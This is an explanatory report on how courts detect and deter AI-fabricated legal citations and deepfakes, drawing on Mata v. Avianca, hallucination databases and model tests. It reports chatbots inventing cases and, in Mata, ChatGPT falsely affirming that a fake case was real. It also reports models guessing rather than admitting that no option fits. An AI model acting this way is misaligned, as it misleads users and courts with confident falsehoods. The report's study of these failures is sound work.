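# How courts and other adversarial institutions detect and deter content fabricated by AI

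## What is an adversarial institution, and how does AI-fabricated material enter one?

An adversarial institution settles a dispute by having the two sides argue before a neutral decision-maker. The courts of the United States and England are the standard example. Each party, usually through a lawyer, gathers its own evidence, finds the law that favours it and challenges the other side's case. A judge, or a jury where the dispute is about facts, then decides based on what the parties have presented. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone in such a dispute has had cheap access to AI systems that write plausible legal arguments. Other systems make plausible recordings. Some of this output is false and ends up in court. It may include a hallucinated citation, which is an AI-generated reference to a source that does not exist or does not say what the filer claims. It may also include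 a deepfake, which is a realistic but false image, video or audio recording made with AI.

An adversarial judge decides on the facts and arguments that the parties bring and does not investigate the facts and the law personally, according to a 1991 Supreme Court opinion quoted in Sklansky's *Anti-Inquisitorialism* (2009). American courts overturn judges who depart from this role. In a 2020 case summarised in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS* (2020), a federal appeals court had rewritten the issues in a criminal appeal and invited three outside organisations to argue them. The Supreme Court called that an abuse of discretion, because courts rely on the parties to frame the issues.

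In the inquisitorial systems of continental Europe and much of Latin America, by contrast, a judge directs the investigation. Aslam (2025) notes in *Pathways to Justice* that much therefore depends on the judge's competence and impartiality. The two systems differ less than their labels suggest. Sklansky says most European scholars call their own modern systems mixed, and Aslam sees each tradition borrowing safeguards from the other.

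A judge can look up a case, but an adversarial system relies mainly on the opponent to check for fabricated material, because the opponent stands to lose if a false claim goes unnoticed.

### The parts of a case citation

Lawyers in these courts often argue by showing that an earlier court decided a similar question the way they want this one decided. These earlier decisions are called precedents, and a judge has to follow some of them, chiefly those of higher courts in the same system. Lawyers cite a precedent in a fixed format, for example *Miller v. United Airlines, Inc.*, 174 F.3d 366, 371–72 (2d Cir. 1999).

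| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Miller v. United Airlines, Inc.* | The names of the parties |
| 174 | The volume |
| F.3d | The reporter, a published series of decisions: here the Federal Reporter, third series |
| 366 | The page on which the decision begins |
| 371–72 | The pinpoint pages, or "pincite", where the relevant passage stands |
| 2d Cir. 1999 | The court (the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which includes New York) and the year |

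In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a correctly formatted citation to a case that ChatGPT had invented. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the federal judge's ruling in the matter, traced the citation to *Greenleaf v. Garlock, Inc.*, a decision by a different appeals court that starts at page 352 of the same volume.

A citation can also be wrong when the case it names is real. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts errors from real filings into five kinds: a case that does not exist, a real case name with another case's volume and page, a wrong pinpoint page, a quotation that does not appear in the decision, and a real decision that does not support the point. In one Pennsylvania lawsuit, a lawyer cited a real defamation ruling for a requirement that the ruling never discusses. A database search would have confirmed that the case existed, so only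 someone who read the ruling would have noticed the problem.

Judges rely on lawyers to cite truthfully because a brief can contain dozens of citations, and reading every cited decision would mean redoing the lawyers' research. Liu and colleagues point out that when filers don't check their citations, the work passes to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges, who are badly placed to do it.

### Candour and the signature

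This reliance rests on two long-standing duties. One is candour to the court, which each US state writes into its rules of professional conduct. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a tribunal or offer evidence the lawyer knows to be false. The lawyer must also correct any material false statement he or she has already made to the tribunal. The ban on false statements matches the American Bar Association's model rule word for word, as given in the ABA's *Candor in Context* (2016).

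A lawyer who trusts a chatbot and files its fabrications has told the court something false, but not "knowingly". Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs civil cases in federal courts, covers much of that gap. Under the rule's text in the University of Iowa's *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions* (2025), a lawyer must sign every pleading and motion, and a party without a lawyer must sign personally. Whoever presents the paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous argument for changing it, and that its factual contentions have evidentiary support or are likely to get it. On the face of the rule, therefore, honest ignorance is no defence if a reasonable inquiry would have cured it.

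Enforcement allows some leniency. An opponent who wants a sanction (a penalty for misconduct in the case) must first serve the motion on the filer and wait 21 days. If the filer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion. A judge can also act without a motion, by ordering the filer to explain why the conduct did not break the rule. Because the filer then has no 21-day period to withdraw or correct the paper, the Second Circuit requires a finding of subjective bad faith, as Castel explains. Either way, the sanction may go no further than deterrence requires. It can be an instruction, a penalty paid to the court or, on an opponent's motion, payment of that opponent's legal fees.

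The last full round of civil rule amendments, in December 2025, did not change any of this to address AI; U.S. Courts lists amendments only to other rules. How much the signature achieves depends on how seriously signers take it, and Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court papers without thinking about what signing means.

### Mata v. Avianca

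In the best-known example, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case as filed too late, because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, allows two years for such claims. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit.

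Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of super search engine. His first prompt asked for an argument and produced general statements with no case law. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated descriptions of decisions that no court had issued. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing on 1 March 2023, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read the filing for style but had not read any of the cases it cited.

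On 15 March Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, seven of which they named, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. LoDuca forwarded the reply without reading it to Schwartz, who read it but withdrew nothing. The judge also searched and got the same result. On 11 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of eight decisions or have the case dismissed, and the next day he added a ninth.

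The lawyers' second filing made matters much worse. LoDuca won an extra week by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April he swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted, with what purported to be copies or excerpts of all but one of the decisions. These opinions were also invented. They had docket numbers and the names of real judges, but made little sense when read carefully. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begins as a claim over one man's death and becomes another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as a precedent. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the ruling was not authentic.

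Schwartz admitted the source on 25 May, twelve weeks after the first filing and only after the judge had ordered LoDuca to show why he should not be sanctioned. His exhibits included screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and got the answer yes.

On 22 June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to send letters enclosing the ruling to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees, so it bore the cost of catching the fabrication. The judge added that the record would have looked "quite different" had the lawyers admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply.

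*Mata* is the starting point of this subject but a poor guide to its present state. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's running database of court decisions, includes a Western Australian appeal from the month before *Mata*, in which the judges found that the authorities cited by a self-represented man were fictitious and wondered whether an AI program had helped him. By 17 May 2026 the database held 1,455 cases.

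### Carelessness, forgery and faked evidence

Judge Castel considered whether the *Mata* lawyers had lied or had merely been sloppy. He wrote that sloppy research alone would have been unreasonable but not in bad faith. But Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet, and LoDuca had avoided reading the papers that would have alerted him to the problem. Courts call this conscious avoidance and can treat it as equivalent to knowledge. A filing can therefore begin as an accident and later become a deception, even if its text doesn't change.

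Forgery is older than AI. In the *Mata* ruling, the judge described a lawyer who was convicted by a jury after he forged a magistrate judge's order, which led his opponent to withdraw an application. Another forger of court orders received 15 months in prison in 2008. The federal statute in those cases covers forged signatures and seals. The ChatGPT opinions had neither, so the judge concluded that the *Mata* lawyers had not violated it. The difference between carelessness and forgery also matters for prevention. A warning or a checking tool may be all that a careless filer needs, but a warning adds nothing for a forger, who already knows that the material is false.

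Fabricated law also differs from fabricated fact in how easily it can be checked. Precedents are public, so anyone with access to the right database can find out whether a cited case exists. There is usually no public record against which to check a faked recording. If one parent in a custody dispute produces fake audio of the other making threats on the phone, the accused parent may know that the call never happened but have little evidence to offer beyond a denial. Some faked facts are easier to expose. A bank, for example, can confirm whether a statement matches its records.

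Lawyers' duties are weaker here too. In its commentary on the candour rule, the D.C. Bar says that lawyers must make a reasonably diligent inquiry before asserting something themselves, but do not vouch for the evidence they offer. Weighing that evidence is the tribunal's job. A lawyer who unknowingly offers a client's deepfake has therefore not broken the rule, though Minnesota's version requires the lawyer to act on learning that material evidence is false. Courts have rules on authentication, which means showing that an item of evidence is what the party offering it says it is. But judging a contested recording may still take technical knowledge that judges and jurors lack. A primer from LSU calls disputes over scientific and statistical evidence the greatest weakness of the adversarial system, for much the same reason.

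AI output is not improper in itself, and Castel saw nothing inherently wrong with a lawyer using a reliable AI tool. If an expert witness shows the jury an AI-generated reconstruction of a car crash and labels it as one, its origin is clear and the dispute is about reliability, meaning whether the method gives correct results when properly applied. If a party presents the same video as dashcam footage, the dispute is about authentication. A genuine AI reconstruction can still be unreliable, so answering one question does not settle the other.

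### Two kinds of defence

An incentive-based defence changes what a person gains or loses by submitting false material. Examples include fines, signed certificates, orders to pay the other side's fees, and Rule 11 itself. A technical defence tests the material, using tools such as citation checkers, deepfake detectors or provenance records. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, showing how the file was made and changed. The rest of this report compares the two kinds of defence.

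Schwartz and LoDuca had a reason to check their citations and a simple way to do it. LoDuca's signature exposed him to sanctions from the start. Schwartz knew of free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation, and he testified that he had looked for *Varghese* and could not find it. He assumed the case was unpublished or hard to access, and the lawyers submitted the fake opinion to the court anyway.

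## How many fabricated citations reach courts, and why do they keep coming?

By 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin's database contained 2,334 court cases involving material fabricated by AI, and new cases had become rarer over the course of the year (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Nobody knows how many fabricated citations have reached courts, because the database can include only those that a judge noticed and wrote about.

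### What the database includes

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the list in April 2025 after realising how little data there was on hallucinations in law. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He includes a decision if the court or tribunal discusses AI use in more than a passing remark and finds, or at least implies, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes some exceptions at his discretion. Most entries concern fake citations, but false quotations and misdescribed rulings count too. He leaves out invented citations with no link to AI, as well as AI use that caused no error.

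The link to AI is mostly inferred. In a copy of the database from early May 2026, the first 50 entries are from the preceding two weeks. The AI tool is listed only as "Implied" in 42 of them, and just four name a product. Usually, then, someone could not find the cited case and concluded that a chatbot had made it up. That is reasonable because, as Liu and colleagues note, such fabrications were rare before language models. But a few entries may be ordinary human mistakes.

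Self-represented litigants account for 28 of those 50 entries and lawyers for 18. The remaining four include people who decide or prosecute cases. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities. Georgia's Supreme Court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and vacated the trial court's order in the same case.

The number of cases grew steeply until the end of 2025. Using data downloaded from the database, Burton counted 9 American cases from 2023, 34 from 2024 and 299 from 2025 up to October in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that the worldwide list had reached about 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. In October 2026, Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* cited 2,203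 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026.

During 2026, however, the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth up to 23 November, according to Robert. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," though he had earlier told Burton there were too many "to be comfortable".

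Part of the decline may reflect delays in finding cases. The four quarters add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the list held only about 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin found roughly a quarter of the older cases after that. More cases from the latest quarters will probably be found too, and the drop from 462 to 376 may shrink. The figure of 117 covers little more than half a quarter, but even doubled it would be well below the summer figure. The cumulative total is still growing, but the number of new cases per quarter is not, although Liu and colleagues wrote in mid-2026 that the number of affected filings was growing steadily.

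Lawyers and self-represented litigants both contributed to the earlier growth in the United States. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn downloaded the database on 9 October 2025 and found 114 American cases involving lawyers and 160 involving self-represented litigants. By 18 February 2026 the number involving lawyers was 239, according to a federal appeals court order quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). At the start of June, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put the American total at 1,058, with about 60% (roughly 635) from self-represented litigants and 40% (roughly 420) from lawyers. Lawyers' cases had thus more than tripled in eight months, while the split between the two groups had barely changed.

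By 12 October the American total was 1,492 out of 2,184 worldwide, according to Vaquill (2026), a vendor of legal AI that took the figures from the database's page. Charlotin told Robert that court information is more accessible in the United States, which partly explains the American share.

### Why the count is neither a total nor a rate

A fabricated citation enters the database only after someone notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds what the judge wrote. If neither the opponent nor the judge looks up the case, the fabrication goes unnoticed. If the opponent looks it up and serves a Rule 11 motion, the filer can withdraw the paper, and the judge may never rule on it. Some lawyers confess before anyone asks. A speaker quoted in the ABA Journal advised writing to the court immediately, because "falling on your sword is the best option". A judge who accepts such a letter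 may see no need to write an opinion.

Even a judge who suspects AI use may not investigate it. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the court warned a self-represented plaintiff about AI without establishing whether the brief contained a hallucination. Charlotin's own citation checker flagged at least two.

Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial legal databases in the United States, now attach warnings to decisions that discuss AI-fabricated citations. UNC Law Library used these warnings to compare three counts in the first week of June 2026.

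| American cases | Total | Federal | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | 1,058 | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis | 889 | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 797 | 645 | 152 |

Charlotin's and Westlaw's counts are fairly close for federal courts, but Charlotin's is more than twice as high for state courts, which hear most American lawsuits. The state total therefore depends heavily on who is searching and how.

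The counts also depend on how a case is defined. In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). That count covers any undisclosed or faulty use of AI, including a police officer's request to Microsoft's Copilot for a victim statement tear-jerking enough to get the highest sentence. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by a barrister named Lee, reached four times the Bureau's number in October, but it includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

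The count can also rise without filers becoming more careless. Judges pay more attention to the problem than they did in 2023, and Westlaw has added a heading for lawyers' use of AI to its index of legal topics. AI use has also grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. More people are also suing without a lawyer, often with a chatbot's help. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports one law firm's finding that self-represented employment suits rose 49% in 2025.

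The count would have risen even if filers had made mistakes at a constant rate, so the growth alone cannot show that penalties fail. By the same reasoning, if more filings involved AI in 2026 and fewer of them led to a ruling about hallucinations, the risk per AI-assisted filing fell faster than the count. The decline could also mean that judges have grown used to the problem and write about it less often.

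*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented American cases of fabrication with about 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023 and estimates a rate of one in 41,000 lawsuits. Clio warns that the 955 cases leave out fabrications that nobody caught. The 40 million lawsuits are also a poor comparison, because many end before anyone files a brief that cites precedent, and many briefs involve no AI. Measuring the real rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of briefs.

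### Which lawyers get caught, and what they tell the judge

Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, read the court orders in the 114 cases in which a lawyer was at fault, which run from *Mata* to October 2025, and looked up the firms. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers appeared more than once, including one whom courts called out in four cases within 30 days.

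These figures describe the lawyers who got caught, and Pfefferkorn has no comparable figures for all lawyers who file briefs. Small firms already handle much of ordinary litigation. They may also have nobody to check a draft, or only a limited research subscription like the one at Schwartz's firm in *Mata*. A plaintiff's lawyer who sues a large company often faces a defence firm with enough staff to look up every case, which raises the chance of detection. The study therefore shows where the known cases come from, but not how much more likely small firms are than others to file fabricated citations.

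Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT came up in 18, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Anthropic's Claude in five and Lexis's tools in three. Chatbots were still the most common source in June 2026, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

Many lawyers tell the judge that they had no time to check their citations. Liu and colleagues cite examples from federal courts in New York, Kansas and New Mexico. In many of the cases Pfefferkorn read, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can be wrong. Pfefferkorn also mentions heavy caseloads, misplaced trust in co-counsel or junior staff, illness and caring for relatives. Less plausibly, one New York lawyer blamed viruses and malware on his computer, and the judge fined him $1,500.

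All these explanations come from people who are trying to avoid a penalty and so have a reason to plead ignorance. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviewed 23 cases in which courts had sanctioned lawyers. In many of them, judges noted that admitting the use of AI was the simplest way to get a lighter sanction.

It is still plausible, because AI text now appears where nobody asked for it. In a case reported in November 2026, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court in London. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian as understanding that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

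Self-represented litigants are less able than lawyers to check citations. Liu and colleagues report that American courts have found that many of these litigants do not know that AI can invent cases and cannot use the commercial databases. The official federal records system charges by the page, and a commercial search can cost up to $100, so an American judge can't assume that checking whether a case exists is simple. Canada has a free public database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so a Canadian tribunal could point out that the check takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

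### How often chatbots invent citations

To find out whether newer models fabricate less, Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The prompts asked for documents similar to those in which courts had found fabrications. The models ran from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each had been the default for free ChatGPT users, so these are the models a self-represented litigant would most likely have used.

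The researchers then looked up more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of American court decisions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist, or if the volume and page belonged to a case with another name. They counted a real case as correct even if it was cited for something it does not say, so the results are a lower bound.

Newer models were not reliably better at avoiding hallucinated citations. GPT-3.5 hallucinated about 25% of its citations, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If the latter two were equally accurate, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries.

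They also put more citations into each document, which adds work even if the error rate stays the same. If each citation independently has a 6.57% chance of being false, a brief with 10 citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one fabrication, and a brief with 30 has an 87% chance. The checker has to look up all 30 because a false citation looks like a true one.

Each lookup also takes longer when the cases are little known. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations each, while the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105. A judge may recognise a landmark on sight, and any free database will have it. A real but obscure ruling may be missing from the free databases, so a failed search doesn't prove that a case was fabricated.

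Lower error rates make spot checks less useful. At GPT-3.5's 25% error rate, someone who looked up three citations at random had a 58% chance of finding a fake. At 6.57%, the chance is 18%, and a lawyer who finds three genuine cases may well stop checking.

Liu and colleagues also expect more filings, because AI makes drafting cheaper. They compare this to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

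Their series ends in late 2025, and later tests measure something else. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) put 950 questions about law, medicine, research and coding to various models, asked follow-up questions and told the models to support factual claims with citations. A claim counted as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of its claims. Without web search, the rate was about 60%. These rates are averages over four fields and include claims that cite a real source for made-up details, so they are not comparable with the 6.57%.

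Demir tested several models on the market in autumn 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model received a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case left blank. It had to choose the right description from five options or answer that none of them fitted. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right description with one from another case, so none of the options fitted. On those questions, the six text-generating models still picked a description 38% to 86% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often, and GPT-4o-mini, an older model, did so most often.

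All six models were inexpensive and ran with little or no reasoning, so a stronger model might do better. Multiple choice is also very different from drafting a brief. But the test isolates one way bad citations arise, which is that a model supplies another authority when the right one is missing. Demir cites earlier research that attributes this to how developers train and grade models, since a model that always guesses scores higher than one that expresses uncertainty.

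The same kind of error is common in court. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir cites, someone used a real authority for a point it does not support. Models that invent fewer cases will not necessarily make fewer of these errors.

### Specialised legal research tools

Legal publishers sell AI tools that are meant to avoid fabrication by searching a collection of real decisions and then having a language model write an answer from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh 2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owners of Lexis and Westlaw, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. The tests date from the first half of 2024 and the publishers have since released new products, though people still quote the range as if it were current. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was wrong or if the source it cited did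 not support it, so the range does not measure how often the tools invent cases.

The 17% to 33% range is more than two years old but remains the best available figure for the specialised tools. A later test covered ChatGPT, which is not a specialised legal tool. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI scored ChatGPT at 80% on a set of legal research questions and human lawyers at 71%, according to DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*. Also, a high score for right answers does not mean that every citation was real.

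These tools appear in recent court decisions. Of the four entries from spring 2026 that name a product, three name a legal one: LexisNexis, its Protégé assistant and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. In the first of these, a New York lawyer received a $2,500 sanction after citing seven fabricated cases. Such attributions may be unreliable, because a lawyer has a reason to blame a respectable product. In January 2026, for example, a federal judge in California refused to sanction a lawyer over a nonexistent case, accepting that the mistake came from relying on Bloomberg Law and was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

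Lawyers may also misunderstand the AI tools they have bought. Outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight court filings cited nonexistent authorities. Brinsa recounts in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that the lawyer who had used the AI platform wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked its own citations.

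## Who catches a fabricated citation, and when does nobody?

When a lawyer wrongly trusts a research tool, an adversarial system relies on the opposing side to notice the mistake. Economists have worked out the conditions under which a decision-maker can rely on rivals to expose each other, but cases involving AI-fabricated citations often don't meet them.

### Why rivals should expose falsehood

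Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the old belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties know things the decision-maker does not. They can withhold information but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they disclose.

Under those rules, a shrewd decision-maker may not need competition. Suppose a seller can prove from service records whether a car has had no accidents, one or two. A buyer who knows the records exist treats silence as bad news, so the seller of a car with no accidents shows them. Silence now suggests one or two accidents, so the seller of a car with one accident shows them too. Only the seller of a car with two accidents stays silent, and the buyer correctly infers that it has had two.

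This reasoning fails if the buyer doesn't know what records to expect or doesn't suspect that silence is hiding something. Adding a second seller may not help, since both may have something to hide. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is generally not enough for such a decision-maker unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition as a requirement that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is. A lawsuit seems to meet this condition, because a fact that hurts one side usually helps the other. A judge who knows little about the dispute can wait for the party who benefits from a fact to bring it up.

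Someone also has to search for the evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole explain why two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator. Nobody can observe how hard an investigator looks, so any reward has to depend on the decision that follows. A lone investigator who has found a strong argument for the plaintiff gains nothing by finding an equally strong one for the defendant, because the two cancel out and the decision is the same as if neither had been found. Two advocates, each rewarded when their own side wins, both have a reason to keep looking, though each may hide what hurts their side.

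Fabricated citations undermine this reasoning, starting with its assumption that parties can withhold the truth but cannot fake it. A citation is only an assertion until someone looks it up, so a judge who accepts one unchecked is treating an assertion as proof.

The opponent needs the means and the motive to check citations. Most lawyers have access to a legal database, and any lawyer would want to show the judge that the other side's best case does not exist. But checking takes time on every brief and helps only with the rare one that contains a fake. An opponent who expects to win on other grounds, or who agrees with the legal point, has little reason to look up the case cited for it.

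Economists who allow for lying usually assume that it has a cost. In Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs* (2009), parties can distort their evidence, but at a cost that limits how far they go. Before chatbots, inventing a plausible precedent took some legal skill and an intention to deceive. A chatbot can invent one in seconds, often for someone who only asked for help with research. That person isn't deciding whether to lie, so a heavier penalty can influence them only by making them check the citation.

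### Who notices first

Ten American cases give a rough picture of who catches fabricated citations in practice. It is reasonably clear who noticed the problem in each, but the cases are not a random sample.

| Case | First to notice |
|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (federal court, New York) | Opponent |
| *LeTennier* (state appeal, New York) | Opponent |
| *Campos & Munoz* (state appeal, California) | Opponent, after the trial court had adopted the fake cases |
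| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (federal court, New York) | Another defendant's lawyer |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (state appeal, California) | Court |
| *Nuvola v. Wright* (state trial court, Minnesota) | Court |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (federal court, Mississippi) | Court |
| *Payne v. State* (state supreme court, Georgia) | Court |
| Lifetime Well's dispute with IBSpot.com (federal court, Pennsylvania) | Court |
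| A case before a federal magistrate judge in Delaware | Court |

The court found the fabrication first in six of the ten cases. The true share is probably lower, because an opponent who finds a fake can get the filer to withdraw the paper without any ruling, and judges have a particular reason to write about cases in which the opponent missed the problem. Still, opponents clearly miss many fabrications that a court then finds by looking up the cited cases. Judges usually write that "the Court" could not locate a case, so it is unclear whether the judge or a law clerk searched for it.

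An attentive opponent may catch only some of the false citations and quotations in a filing. In the Pennsylvania case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noticed false citations in IBSpot.com's motion and began drafting an order requiring its lawyers to explain. The judge then waited to see whether Lifetime Well's lawyers would also use false citations. They did not, and they pointed out one quotation in the motion that did not appear in the cited opinion. The court described the motion's false citations or quotations as "readily apparent".

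Getting caught does not always stop a filer from citing fake cases. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the plaintiff's lawyer in *LeTennier* found six nonexistent cases in the defence's opening brief. The defence blamed citation or formatting errors, and cited more fake cases in doing so. In its reply brief, it admitted "a serious error" but again cited fake cases, bringing the total to 23. An opponent who catches one bad brief may therefore have to check every later one.

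Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a court in Delaware discovered false authorities in a brief and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of the three lawyers involved. The third, local counsel, said the brief had reached him at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

### What the finder gains

A lawyer who exposes a fabricated citation weakens the other side's argument and credibility. The judge decides whether the lawyer's client also recovers the cost of the search.

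Judge Failla's February 2026 ruling in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a federal case in New York, describes one such search from beginning to end. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued a long list of online sellers over its trademarks. On 20 June 2025 two of them, Affable and Top Experience, each asked the court to dismiss the complaint. Two days later Top's lawyer, Joel MacMull, emailed Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, a list of the false citations in Affable's brief. He asked Feldman to withdraw the brief and tell the judge why, and warned that Top's lawyers would otherwise have an ethical duty to report it.

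Feldman replied that he had lost access to some legal databases and could not verify certain citations. He asked MacMull to "run" a corrected draft, which MacMull and the judge both understood as a request to check its citations for him. MacMull refused. Feldman then falsely claimed to have already notified the court. On 26 June MacMull wrote to the judge himself, listing at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. He also mentioned, as a stylistic clue, that the brief had two largely duplicate introductions in a row.

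In his response to the judge, Feldman compared his duties to those of scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal. He also attributed a quotation to the *Mata* judge, but the court searched for the words on Google and found them in an article on a law firm's website. In August MacMull found another invented case in Feldman's proposed reply brief. Because of Feldman's citations, the judge struck the motion papers of his client, Affable, and entered default judgment against it.

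MacMull does not fit the economists' picture of a rival very well. Top and Affable were both defendants who wanted the complaint dismissed, and Top had no obvious reason to want Affable's motion to fail. MacMull's emails appealed to professional duty. Flycatcher had a much clearer motive and ended up with the default judgment, but MacMull may simply have been quicker, since he sent his list only two days after the filing.

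Failla allowed MacMull to apply for his fees under the court's power to award them when a party has acted in bad faith, and under a federal statute that covers lawyers who multiply proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". In October 2026, about 16 months after MacMull's first email, a judge in what appears to be the same case ordered the filer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly.

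Other judges have made smaller awards. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Before This Court, Artificial Intelligence Is Optional. Actual Intelligence Is Mandatory* (2025) reports $6,000 in fines and more than $23,000 for the other side's fees in an Oklahoma case in which the plaintiffs' lawyers had filed eleven tainted papers. Mealey's *N.Y. Justice Says AI Train Has Arrived For Lawyers* (2026) reports that two lawyers in Riverhead, New York, had to pay $1,000 each, while their firm owed $8,000 to the firm that had dealt with their fake citations. In both cases, the offenders owed the other side about four times as much as they owed in fines.

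These awards reimburse whoever finds the fabrication but include no bounty. Suppose that one brief in 50 contains a fabrication and that checking a brief takes two hours. A lawyer then spends 98 hours checking clean briefs for every two hours that a judge might order someone else to pay for. Either the client pays for the other 98 hours, or the lawyer treats the checking as part of the job. A filer who withdraws the paper within Rule 11's 21-day period also avoids paying the opponent's fees under the rule.

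### Judges who expect opponents to look

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, a California appeals court discovered that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the plaintiff's opening brief were fabricated (WisBlawg, 2025). The court ordered the plaintiff's lawyer, who had used ChatGPT to improve his appeal briefs, to pay $10,000. It also found the appeal frivolous, which could have entitled the other side to its legal fees.

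The judges refused to award them. They wrote that such an award would be appropriate in some cases, but that these opponents had not alerted the court to the fabrications and had apparently learned of them only from the court's order. WSHB's *First Published Opinion on AI Fabricated Citations in Legal Briefs*, a law firm's summary, gives the opponents' failure to document their costs as a second reason.

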